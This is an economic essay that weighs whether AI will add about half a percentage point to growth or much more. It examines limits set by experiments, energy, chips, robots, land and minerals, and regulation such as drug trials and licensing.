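Research can move quickly when it needs no experiments, as in mathematics. AI has solved famous open problems in the field, and in November 2026 mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Software can check a formal proof much faster than a laboratory can run most experiments. Fourie observes in *AI and the Research Team* that individual mathematicians working with AI now produce research-grade results, whereas in research generally AI is associated with larger teams.

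OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, and that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests. Somebody still had to make and test the proteins to find out which ones worked. A protein that binds is also only an early step towards a medicine, which has to work in cells, animals and eventually patients.

Cowen thinks most sciences resemble protein design more than mathematics, because researchers can't test most scientific ideas by simulation. Oettl makes a similar distinction between industries. He divides innovation into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a solution and testing it. AI has transformed the design stage for drugs and chips, but both must still be tested physically. In software, testing is digital too, so AI can repeat all four stages thousands of times.

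Oettl multiplies the four stages together, which corresponds to a σ of 1 and so creates no ceiling. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a model of research in which σ is below 1. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, who wrote the weak-link paper with Tonetti.)

Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how research tasks combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. For the median field, their result is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks of 0.5. They inferred this from differences between the people doing the research, so it may not apply to machines. Jones also offers supporting examples, such as statistical software. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly as fast.

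Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive and people kept doing their present tasks, research would move 2.25 times as fast for the same money. This figure comes from the same formula as Erdil and Besiroglu's weak-link calculation, in which freed resources move to the remaining tasks. The speed-up would be much larger if AI also took over human tasks.

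| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up with infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to take over a little more than half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. These maximum speed-ups also assume that microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings improve as much as software does. If AI can improve only half of the non-labour inputs and takes over no human tasks, the maximum speed-up falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

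In the model, superintelligent AI would speed up research much more in some fields than in others. Suppose AI does all the thinking at no cost and the money saved goes into experiments. If experiments now make up 10% of a field's costs, research could move up to 100 times as fast. The maximum is 4 times as fast if they make up 50%, and about 1.6 times if they make up 80%.

AI has already produced large gains in single steps of research. GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists knew before. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which used to take years of lab work to determine. In *AI in Research & Development*, a 2026 talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Benjamin Jones said that AlphaFold would help drug research but not speed up the discovery of cancer medicines tenfold, because so many experimental steps follow.

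### Better experiments and automated laboratories

The main reply is that AI can improve experiments too, by choosing more promising candidates so that a laboratory learns more from each test. With an 11% success rate, a laboratory has to test about 26 protein designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. If AI doubled the success rate, about 12 would be enough. That would halve the cost of testing but may save little time, since a laboratory can test 26 proteins side by side.

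Robots could also run the experiments. In Benjamin Jones's model, once AI has made everything else free, doubling the number of experiments per dollar doubles the speed of research. In a field that spends half its money on experiments, automated laboratories that ran 2.5 times as many per dollar would raise the speed-up from fourfold to tenfold. Making experiments cheaper would therefore speed up research far more than further gains in intelligence would.

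However, running more experiments per dollar does not make each one finish sooner. An automated laboratory can work through the night and run thousands of samples at once, but cells still take time to grow, and a study of how a material ages over five years takes five years unless researchers find a reliable shortcut. Trammell's limit therefore also applies to robot laboratories. They would help most where experiments are short and cheap, as in much of chemistry, and least where researchers must wait for people to age or fall ill.

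Laboratory work also requires abilities that a superintelligent AI without a body would lack. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. AI could direct human technicians, but the number of technicians would then limit the number of experiments.

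### How much growth comes from research

Even a large speed-up in research might add little to GDP growth if research causes only a small part of growth today. US total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 0.8% a year between 1988 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to research funded by private firms. Epoch AI adds a similar amount for public research, which brings the total to about 0.4 points, or half of TFP growth. Output per hour of work grew by 1.9% a year, mostly because of investment in equipment, better management, experience on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

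If AI made research 2.25 times as productive, those 0.4 points would become 0.9, an increase equal to Cowen's half-point. A 1.44-fold speed-up would add less than 0.2 points. A tenfold speed-up would add 3.6, in line with Epoch AI's view that a technology used only to automate research would add at least a few points a year. These initial effects would shrink as ideas became harder to find.

The 0.4 figure may be too low, because it is hard to separate research from the growth it makes possible. Firms buy new equipment partly because somebody invented it, and managers improve their methods partly by using new tools. Benjamin Jones starts from a broader base, long-run productivity growth of 1.8% a year. Raising it by the same factor of 1.44 gives about 2.6%, a gain of 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.2. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times today's level, compared with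 about 15 times at 1.8% growth.

Epoch AI concludes that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work, since the US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. It also expects that AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job, including the physical parts, only when it can do most other jobs too. If Epoch is right, slow research gives little support to Cowen's forecast. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, digital workers produce growth of 30% a year without any new ideas, provided that firms can build and power enough machines.

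## Electricity, chips, machines and land

A design for a bridge carries no traffic until somebody has poured the concrete, and the AI that drew it needs chips and electricity of its own. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, express this dependence with a production function:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *S*)

*K* is physical capital, which includes chips and robots as well as buildings and equipment. *S* is the thinking that directs it, done by people or by AI. The assumed elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is below 1, so once AI makes thinking plentiful, physical capital limits output and its owners collect most of the income. If σ is 0.5 and the two start with equal shares of income, ten times as much thinking raises capital's share from 50% to 91%, and a hundred times as much raises it to 99%. AI software may earn a great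 deal for a while, but its share eventually falls towards zero because it can spread to all available hardware.

Scarce capital can still grow fast, because an economy can use its output to build more capital. Growiec and colleagues expect economic growth to speed up in this scenario. How much it speeds up depends on how quickly firms can add power stations, chips and robots, and on whether minerals or land run short.

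### Electricity

Cowen told Patel that energy was another "huge" constraint. He doubted that the United States was good at expanding its energy supply, and thought new nuclear plants might take ten years or more and then provide only a "smidgen" of what very fast growth would need. The Complex Systems podcast episode *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist* similarly says that continuing to scale up AI requires building physical infrastructure, mostly for power generation and transmission.

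The amount of energy needed for economic growth depends on efficiency. If the energy used per unit of output falls by 2% a year and total GDP grows at an annual rate *g*, energy use grows by (1 + *g*) × 0.98 − 1 a year.

| Total GDP growth per year | Growth in energy use per year | Time for energy use to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5% | about 150 years |
| 5% | 2.9% | 24 years |
| 10% | 7.8% | 9 years |
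| 20% | 17.6% | 4.3 years |
| 30% | 27.4% | 2.9 years |

According to the International Energy Agency, world energy demand grew by 2.2% in 2024 and electricity demand by 4.3%. Electricity generation has grown much faster in some countries, by nearly 8% a year in the US between 1950 and 1973 and by about 12% a year in China between 2000 and 2011. If energy as a whole grew at those rates, it could support GDP growth of about 10% and 14% a year, respectively.

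No large economy has expanded its energy supply at close to the 27% a year that explosive growth would require. Energy constraints therefore make economic growth of 30% a year doubtful, but they are weak evidence that growth would be only 2.5%.

The 2% improvement in efficiency might not continue, since an economy full of data centres could use more energy per dollar of output. Without any improvement, growth of 2.5% would need 2.5% more energy a year, still far below historical record rates. The IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. That growth of 15% a year would raise world electricity demand by only about 0.3% a year.

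Demand is more concentrated in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. New supply often has to wait for a grid connection. The laboratory found that a typical power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008.

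Construction times vary by technology. Developers can usually build a large solar farm in one to two years. A gas plant takes two to three, but companies that ordered large turbines in 2025 often faced waits until about 2030. At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, builders poured the first concrete for two new reactors in 2013, and the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. Cowen's ten years is a fair estimate for American nuclear power, but not for solar panels and batteries. A data centre can also avoid some of the queue by generating power on site.

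*The Agentic Economy* (2026) adds cooling and reliability to the local obstacles. A weak grid could hold back AI even in a country whose firms have eagerly adopted the software, and the usual indicators of digital readiness would not reveal the problem. But much AI work can be done in other countries with spare power, so a local shortage limits the local data-centre industry more than it limits AI worldwide. Robots cannot avoid a local shortage this way because they must draw power where they work.

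### Chips

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an economy in which machines did all the work could double its physical output about every year. The calculations are in a series of technical posts, the first of which, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, estimates how much computing such an economy would need.

It uses the same estimate as Erdil and Besiroglu, that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A server with eight advanced AI chips performs about 30 times as many and runs around the clock, so it could do the thinking of about 130 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, or roughly $3,300 per worker replaced.

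The brain estimate is uncertain by a factor of thousands, and AI may use computing less efficiently than the brain does. The next table applies these figures to the US workforce of about 165 million people.

| Computing needed per worker | Servers | Cost | Electricity, compared with current US generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.3 million | $0.5 trillion | 3% |
| 10 times as much | 13 million | $5.4 trillion | 32% |
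| 100 times as much | 127 million | $54 trillion | 320% |

In the first row, chips and power are hardly bottlenecks. In the last row, the country would have to triple its electricity supply just to power data centres. So the efficiency of AI matters more than any forecast of chip production or power-plant construction.

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better software cuts the computing needed for a fixed task to a third or less. Together, these gains cut the cost of a given AI workload to a quarter or less each year. If that continued, the hundredfold difference between the first and last rows would disappear in a little over three years. But more capable models may need more computing, which would offset part of the gain.

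Spending on AI hardware has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, but that can't last. At that rate, an industry that spent $500 billion in one year would spend $49 trillion five years later, more than the world's total annual investment today. From then on, spending on chips could grow no faster than the economy.

Chip factories also limit the pace because they take years to build. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. The most advanced plants need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it sells a few dozen a year.

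In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that doubling advanced chip production every year would be the main obstacle to rapid growth, perhaps after the first few doublings. Someone replied that chips make up a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that building more chip capacity can offset long lead times. They also conceded that the data, which group chipmaking with other industries, might hide the problem.

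The concern about shortages seems justified for the first several years. A lithography machine costs little relative to the economy, but a firm may be unable to buy one at any price. Such a shortage would probably delay growth more than permanently reduce it. The length of the delay depends on spare capacity, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates. In its example, physical computing capacity grows by about 28% a year. Hardware never holds AI back if that capacity is eight times what human-level AI needs when the software is ready, but if it is only three quarters of what is needed, both human-level AI and superintelligence arrive late.

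Half a percentage point of US growth is about $150 billion of extra output a year. If a digital worker adds as much as a person costs to employ, about $70,000 a year, producing that much would take 2.2 million more digital workers annually. At the central estimate, the servers to run them would cost about $7 billion. If AI needed 100 times as much computing, the servers would cost $710 billion, or more than 2% of GDP. Chips could therefore hold AI's contribution to growth near half a point if AI stayed very inefficient, but the recent fall in costs makes that inefficiency unlikely to last.

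Expensive electricity would have little effect on AI data centres. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts electricity at 3.8% of an AI data centre's revenue, so even tripling its price would add costs equal to less than 8% of revenue. Data centres could usually outbid an aluminium smelter for power, so a shortage would reduce growth partly by raising costs for everyone else.

### Robots

With enough chips and power, AI can do unlimited thinking, but people or machines still have to move materials. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate machines. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them, so the hardware can do skilled work under competent control. Today's AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are much simpler than a plumber's work.

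Controlling a body may take far more computing than reasoning does. Bara cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for tasks such as handling objects and finding a route through a building. The low end matches the brain estimate. At the high end, a robot would need about 33 of the servers described above, which would cost $14 million. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, the price would drop to $14,000 in five years. With hardware improvements alone, the same drop would take 17 years. The human brain can do these tasks, so the high figure probably reflects inefficient present methods rather than a physical minimum.

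Robot bodies may become cheap sooner. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the cost of current full-sized models in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but forecasts that mass production will bring it below $100,000. A robot that did work worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it cost $30,000, or 20 weeks if it cost $100,000.

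Companies still make very few humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of these repeat a narrow set of movements.

According to an Epoch AI study cited in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surges. They made 13,000 in 2025, so output would have to grow by a factor of 3.3 to 4.1 every year. The same study found that production of established kinds of robots doubled every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, manufacturers would make only about 170,000 to 830,000 humanoids in 2030.

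A robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would produce about $260,000 a year. At today's wages, the United States would need to add about 580,000 such robots each year to raise growth by half a percentage point. If they worked only as many hours as people do, it would need to add 2.5 million a year. On the slower path, a shortage of robots could therefore keep their contribution to US growth below half a point until around 2030, even if every robot were as able as a human worker. But production that doubled every ten months would rise twelvefold in the next three years, so the shortage would not last for decades.

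### How fast machines could build more machines

Robot production can keep doubling only if the industries that supply it grow too. A robot factory needs steel, the steelworks needs electricity and ore, and the power company needs transformers. To estimate how fast this whole network could expand, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

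Suppose an industry uses equipment worth 60 to make machinery worth 100 a year. Each year it uses up 50 in materials and energy, and its equipment loses 10 in value through wear. If it turns the remaining 40 into new equipment, its capacity grows at a rate of 40/60, or 0.67 a year, and doubles in about a year. It can keep growing at that rate if it has robots to operate the new machines.

For many industries, the mathematician John von Neumann's method finds the mix of output that lets all of them grow together as fast as possible:

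*λBx* = (*I* − *A* − *D*)*x*

Here *x* lists each industry's output and *λ* is the common growth rate. For each unit of output, *B* gives the capital an industry needs, *A* the goods it uses up and *D* the equipment it wears out. *I* stands for output itself, so the right-hand side is the output left for building new capacity.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* applies this to production methods from 2017 and then adds several obstacles. The next table shows its main results, converted into yearly growth. "Emergency hours" means that factories run as intensively as they could in a national emergency.

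| Assumptions | Growth in physical output per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's factory hours | 75% | 1.2 years |
| Emergency hours | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Emergency hours, costlier mining and construction delays | 80% | 1.2 years |
| The same, with part of output going to consumption | 38% | 2.2 years |

The delays are one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as assumed, output at today's factory hours would double in just over two years.

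*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that these estimates are too low because they assume production methods stay the same. Today's methods save labour because labour is expensive, and they use equipment that lasts for decades because interest rates are low. Firms with almost free labour and very profitable investments would choose different methods.

These rates apply only once the economy consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's US economy produces too many consumer goods and services, and too little metal and machinery, to start growing that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates the fastest transition to a heavy-industry economy that keeps people's consumption at today's level. Energy grows the slowest of the critical sectors because it is already large and its plants are expensive. At today's operating hours, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years. With round-the-clock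 operation, construction delays and realistic saving, the first doubling takes four to five years and the second about half as long.

Doubling in 4.3 years means growing by 17.5% a year, almost exactly the rate the earlier energy example required for 20% GDP growth. Even with saving of 30% and a one-year delay in all construction, energy output doubles in under seven years, which is growth of about 11% a year. Energy supply would then allow GDP to grow by about 13% a year.

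However, the calculation assumes a planner who directs every input to its best use and robots that can already do all the work. Real investors would build in the wrong places, wait for permits and hesitate over untested machines. The result is therefore best read as an estimate of what the physical production system allows.

Cautious investment would mostly delay the acceleration. A simpler calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* assumes a self-contained robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output would double in about five years if the rest of the country invested 13% of GDP in the robot economy each year, and in about twelve years if it invested 0.1%.

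Physical output also differs from GDP, as Binder emphasises. Manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities make up about 18% of US GDP. If these sectors alone became infinitely productive and nobody changed jobs, the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5 gives a GDP gain of only 22%, or about 0.7 percentage points a year over 30 years. So if robots stayed out of services, GDP growth could remain close to Cowen's forecast despite an industrial boom. But Binder expects robots to cook, clean and drive as well, and robots that can wire factories could presumably also rewire houses.

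### Minerals and land

Firms can build more power plants and robots, but they cannot make more land. A fixed input makes each additional machine a little less productive, as a fixed workforce does. The size of this effect depends on the input's share of income.

The earlier economy with *A* = 2 saves 20% of its output and would grow by 30% a year if production needed no land. If land earns a fixed share *ε* of income, output is proportional to *K*^(1−*ε*), and the growth rate falls as the stock of machines grows.

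| Machines, compared with the start | Output growth if land earns 5% of income | Output growth if land earns 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 24% |
| 10 times | 24% | 12% |
| 100 times | 21% | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 17% | about 0% |

An input with a small share limits growth only weakly. Even after a thousandfold increase in machines, the first economy still grows by 17% a year. The second stops growing, but only once its output is about 250 times its starting level.

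Land's share of income stays fixed only if the elasticity of substitution between land and machines (σ) is 1. If σ is lower, land's share rises as land becomes scarcer. With σ at 0.5 and a starting share of 5%, output could never exceed 20 times its initial level. An economy growing by 30% a year would approach that ceiling within about 11 years, while one growing by 2.5% would take about 120. If σ is above 1, land's share shrinks and land limits growth less.

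Copper miners have substituted poorer ore for richer ore, with the copper content falling from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, miners would dig ore with about 0.15% copper and need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

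Firms would probably switch to aluminium before then. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones. Aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, so its supply depends mainly on the electricity needed to smelt it, about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne. A copper shortage would therefore lead to somewhat higher demand for energy.

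Mining is only about 1% of output, according to Binder, so tripling its costs would take up only another 2%. Oil is the exception, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. At today's costs, switching to solar power with batteries or to nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about one year to nearly two, which is still growth of more than 40% a year.

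Erdil and Besiroglu note that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land grew in proportion to output, the economy could become 67 times as large before buildings covered all habitable land. That would take 16 years at 30% annual growth, or 170 years at 2.5%. Few people would want to live on such a planet, but taller buildings would delay the problem. Land in particular places, such as central London, is much scarcer, but that scarcity mainly raises rents.

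### Construction delays and physical limits

Heat may be a firmer limit than space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) treats energy supply and the disposal of waste heat as the fundamental physical limits to growth. Energy supply has plenty of room to grow, since by Erdil and Besiroglu's conservative estimate, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use.

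Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At 60 times today's consumption, that heat would be about 2.3 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. If energy use grew by 17.6% a year, as in the example with 20% GDP growth, it would reach that level in about 25 years. With GDP growth of 2.5%, it would take about nine centuries. Solar panels would add less heat than nuclear plants, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight the panels absorb anyway.

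Physical limits of this kind could end explosive growth within a few decades, but they are far too distant to explain a boost of only half a point. Delays in construction affect growth much sooner. To see how much they matter, return to the industry whose equipment produces 0.67 units of new equipment a year per unit in use. If each new unit starts work *T* years after the industry pays for it, the growth rate *λ* satisfies

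*λe*^(*λT*) = 0.67

The last column of the next table assumes that the industry reinvests only a fifth of what it could, which lowers the 0.67 to 0.13.

| Delay before new equipment works | Growth per year if all surplus is reinvested | Growth per year if a fifth is reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 14% |
| 1 year | 54% | 13% |
| 5 years | 25% | 9% |
| 10 years | 16% | 7% |

A five-year delay, like the typical wait to connect an American power project, would prevent explosive growth even with full reinvestment. But a ten-year delay on every machine, combined with low reinvestment, would still allow growth of 7% a year. Holding growth to 2.5% would require a delay of about 70 years.

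Erdil and Besiroglu likewise conclude that physical capital would block explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew. They point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% in some years. When Patel made the same comparison, Cowen answered that China had started from an income of about $200 per person. The objection is fair because China could copy factories that already existed elsewhere. But an automated economy could copy its own factories, and Binder's estimates require no invention beyond the AI and robots that replace the workers.

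All of these growth rates depend on machines doing the physical work. Without capable robots, human crews would still have to build the power lines, chip plants and data centres, and a shortage of electricians would slow all three. AI could plan the projects better, and higher wages would draw displaced office workers into the trades. Human crews also built the American and Chinese power systems during their fastest expansions, so growth could still be several percentage points higher even without capable robots.

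Cowen's forecast of an extra half a percentage point of annual growth becomes plausible if energy supply grows far more slowly than builders could manage. US electricity use was almost flat from 2007 to the early 2020s. If energy supply grew by only 0.5% a year and efficiency improved by 2%, total growth would be about 2.5%, which matches his forecast. US energy supply grew much faster than that in the 1950s and 1960s, with poorer technology. Physical limits cannot explain the difference, or why the wait for a grid connection more than doubled after 2008.

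## Regulation, legal liability and political resistance

Firms could build power lines and factories faster than they do, but they often have to wait for permission. Cowen's main example of such a delay is the time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes to approve new drugs.

### How much sooner a drug would arrive

A drug company first has to find a promising molecule and test it in cells and animals. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives averages of 4.5 years for discovery and one year for this preclinical testing. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I checks safety and dose in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients.

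The next table shows what happens if AI makes only discovery ten times faster. The lengths of the trials and of regulatory review are averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

| Stage | Years now | Years with faster discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Preclinical testing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 3.3 |
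| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 16.0 | 12.0 |

The drug in the table arrives four years sooner, after 12 years instead of 16. Cowen told Patel that a drug that might have taken 20 years could now take 10. Halving the table's 16 years would also require cutting trials and review from 10.5 years to about 6.5.

Money and patients limit how many new drugs arrive each year. Long trials delay the benefit of better ideas, but they don't by themselves limit the number of drugs. If companies ran ten times as many trials at once, they would eventually produce ten times as many drugs. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve only about 12% of candidates. Testing ten times as many candidates of the same quality would cost roughly $1.4 trillion a year. If AI instead raised the success rate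 from 12% to 48%, today's spending could produce about four times as many drugs.

### Which delays come from rules

The FDA's review takes little more than one of the 16 years and the trials take much longer, so instant approval would help less than Cowen's example suggests. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo disputes Amodei's prediction that trials will take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Showing that a drug works takes time, even when it is almost certain to work.

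Teslo's example is osteoporosis, where tests in rats predict human results unusually well. Phase III trials for the disease succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. But fractures are infrequent, so these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage trials.

Even this waiting time depends partly on rules. If regulators accept higher bone density as evidence that a drug prevents fractures, a trial can end sooner. The effort to win that acceptance took 12 years, a delay Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. To test a drug against ageing, researchers might have to follow patients for decades.

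Companies also lose time organising trials. The health-data company IQVIA found that enrolling patients took 15.9 months in 2024 and that gaps between trials added 17 months to a typical programme (*Global Trends in R&D 2025*, 2025). The gaps grew by another three months in 2025 (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026). Clinical development as a whole lengthened from 8.9 years to 10 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) while AI was improving quickly.

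The US government has begun to shorten the parts of drug development it controls. A voucher programme launched in June 2025 aims to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two, and seven drugs have won approval this way, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts 'unprecedented' initiative to 'restore American leadership' in clinical trials*. In February 2026 the FDA began accepting one large late-stage trial where it had generally required two. Fierce Biotech's *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials* describes measures the FDA announced in June that are meant to shorten Phase I by six to 12 months.

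A voucher and a faster Phase I would together cut the 12 years to about ten and a half. Dropping the second late-stage trial saves money but often little time, because companies can run both trials at once.

Foreign competition prompted much of this. The FDA (2026) complained when it announced another pilot in September that China and Australia complete first trials in humans much faster. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American sites do. The same pressure could lower standards. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes to skip the traditional trial of whether a drug works.

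### How AI-designed drugs have fared

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a lung-scarring disease, shows how AI can speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. AI helped researchers get from a biological target to a drug candidate in 18 months instead of three to four years (Singh, *AI in drug discovery*, 2026). A 71-patient trial then gave promising results. Phase III began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029 (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026). Each of its 320 patients takes the treatment for 52 weeks, so most of those three years go to enrolling people at 47 sites, waiting for the last of them to finish, and analysing the results.

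AI-designed drugs seem to do better than other drugs in Phase I trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a 75% success rate for AI-enabled drugs at small companies, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. The Phase II evidence is mixed. Roland finds no difference, but PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports success rates of 45% for companies built around AI and 29% for the whole industry. All these samples are small, and the comparison groups differ.

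Phase II matters more than Phase I because drugs that reach it are more likely to fail there than in any other phase. In 2011–2020, 7.9% of drugs that entered Phase I won approval, according to the industry association BIO (2021). Raising Phase I success from the usual 52% to 75% would lift the approval rate to about 11%. Also raising Phase II success from 29% to 45% would lift it to about 18%, more than double the 2011–2020 rate.

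No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Some have failed, including Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026). AI might also screen out failures before they reach patients. KSL reports that the start-up BioinvestGPT simulated six high-profile trials and predicted five results correctly, though six cases are too few to show how reliable the method is.

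Drug approval alone could not hold down economic growth. Retail prescription drugs account for only about 1.6% of US GDP, so if their output grew by 10% a year instead of 2%, total growth would rise by 0.13 percentage points. The example supports Cowen's forecast only if regulation has a similar effect on much larger industries.

### Building permits and environmental review

Regulation can slow construction. Builders need zoning approval and permits, and many projects that involve the federal government also need an environmental review. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. Fewer than 1% of federal reviews require a full statement, but many large power lines, mines and highways need one. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for these statements.

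AI could draft an environmental impact statement in hours, but biologists might still have to survey wildlife through a breeding season, and opponents could still sue. These reviews mostly delay projects, whereas zoning can block them altogether, for example by prohibiting apartment towers on land reserved for single-family houses.

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated in 2023 that if output per worker in construction had grown by 1% a year over recent decades instead of falling, productivity growth in the whole economy would have been about 0.18 percentage points a year higher. Regulation explains only part of the shortfall in construction productivity. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues argued in 2024 that land-use rules keep projects and building firms small, and calculated that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if their sizes matched those of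 manufacturers.

Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto estimated in 2020 that new federal rules had together lowered US growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. That is a high estimate, and it excludes benefits that GDP omits, such as cleaner air and safer products. Even so, it is far smaller than the 7.5-point drag needed to cut growth from 10% to 2.5%.

Past estimates may understate the cost of regulation in a faster-growing economy, though, because rules that are a nuisance today could become serious bottlenecks. Suppose a power plant waits five years for a permit. Over that time, demand would rise by 13% if it grew 2.5% a year, but would reach two and a half times its original level if it grew 20% a year.

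### Licences and laws that require a human

About one in five American workers holds an occupational licence. Kleiner and Vorotnikov estimated in 2018 that licensing cost the United States $6–7 billion a year in lost output, and up to $197 billion, or about 1% of GDP, when they included misallocated resources. These are losses in the level of output from keeping out human competitors, and they would be much larger if licensing kept out AI that could do the same work almost for free.

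The weak-link formula suggests that strict licensing would remove about a third of AI's contribution to growth. With σ at 0.3, unlimited AI in all cognitive work, which is a third of the economy, would add 0.6 percentage points a year to growth over 30 years if displaced workers produced nothing else. If licensing laws reserved a quarter of that work for people and barred AI from helping them, AI would add 0.4 points. If displaced workers and other inputs moved to the remaining tasks, the same laws would reduce AI's contribution from 2.0 points to 1.4.

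Most licensing laws are less strict than that and slow AI down much less than requiring a person to do the work, because a licensed person may use AI and sign the result. If a lawyer can check a document in a tenth of the time it used to take to write it, each lawyer can handle up to ten times as many. Even if checking takes a quarter of the time, output per lawyer can quadruple, which is growth of 4.7% a year over 30 years.

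Some US states have recently restricted the use of AI in health care. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though therapists may use it for administrative work. California requires a doctor or other qualified professional to make the final decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. By contrast, Utah started a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor.

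Liability can have the same effect without a ban, since a hospital may keep a doctor in charge only so that someone is liable for mistakes. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that favours limits on lawsuits, estimated that the American liability system cost 2.1% of GDP in 2022. Much of that money compensates victims, so it is not all lost output.

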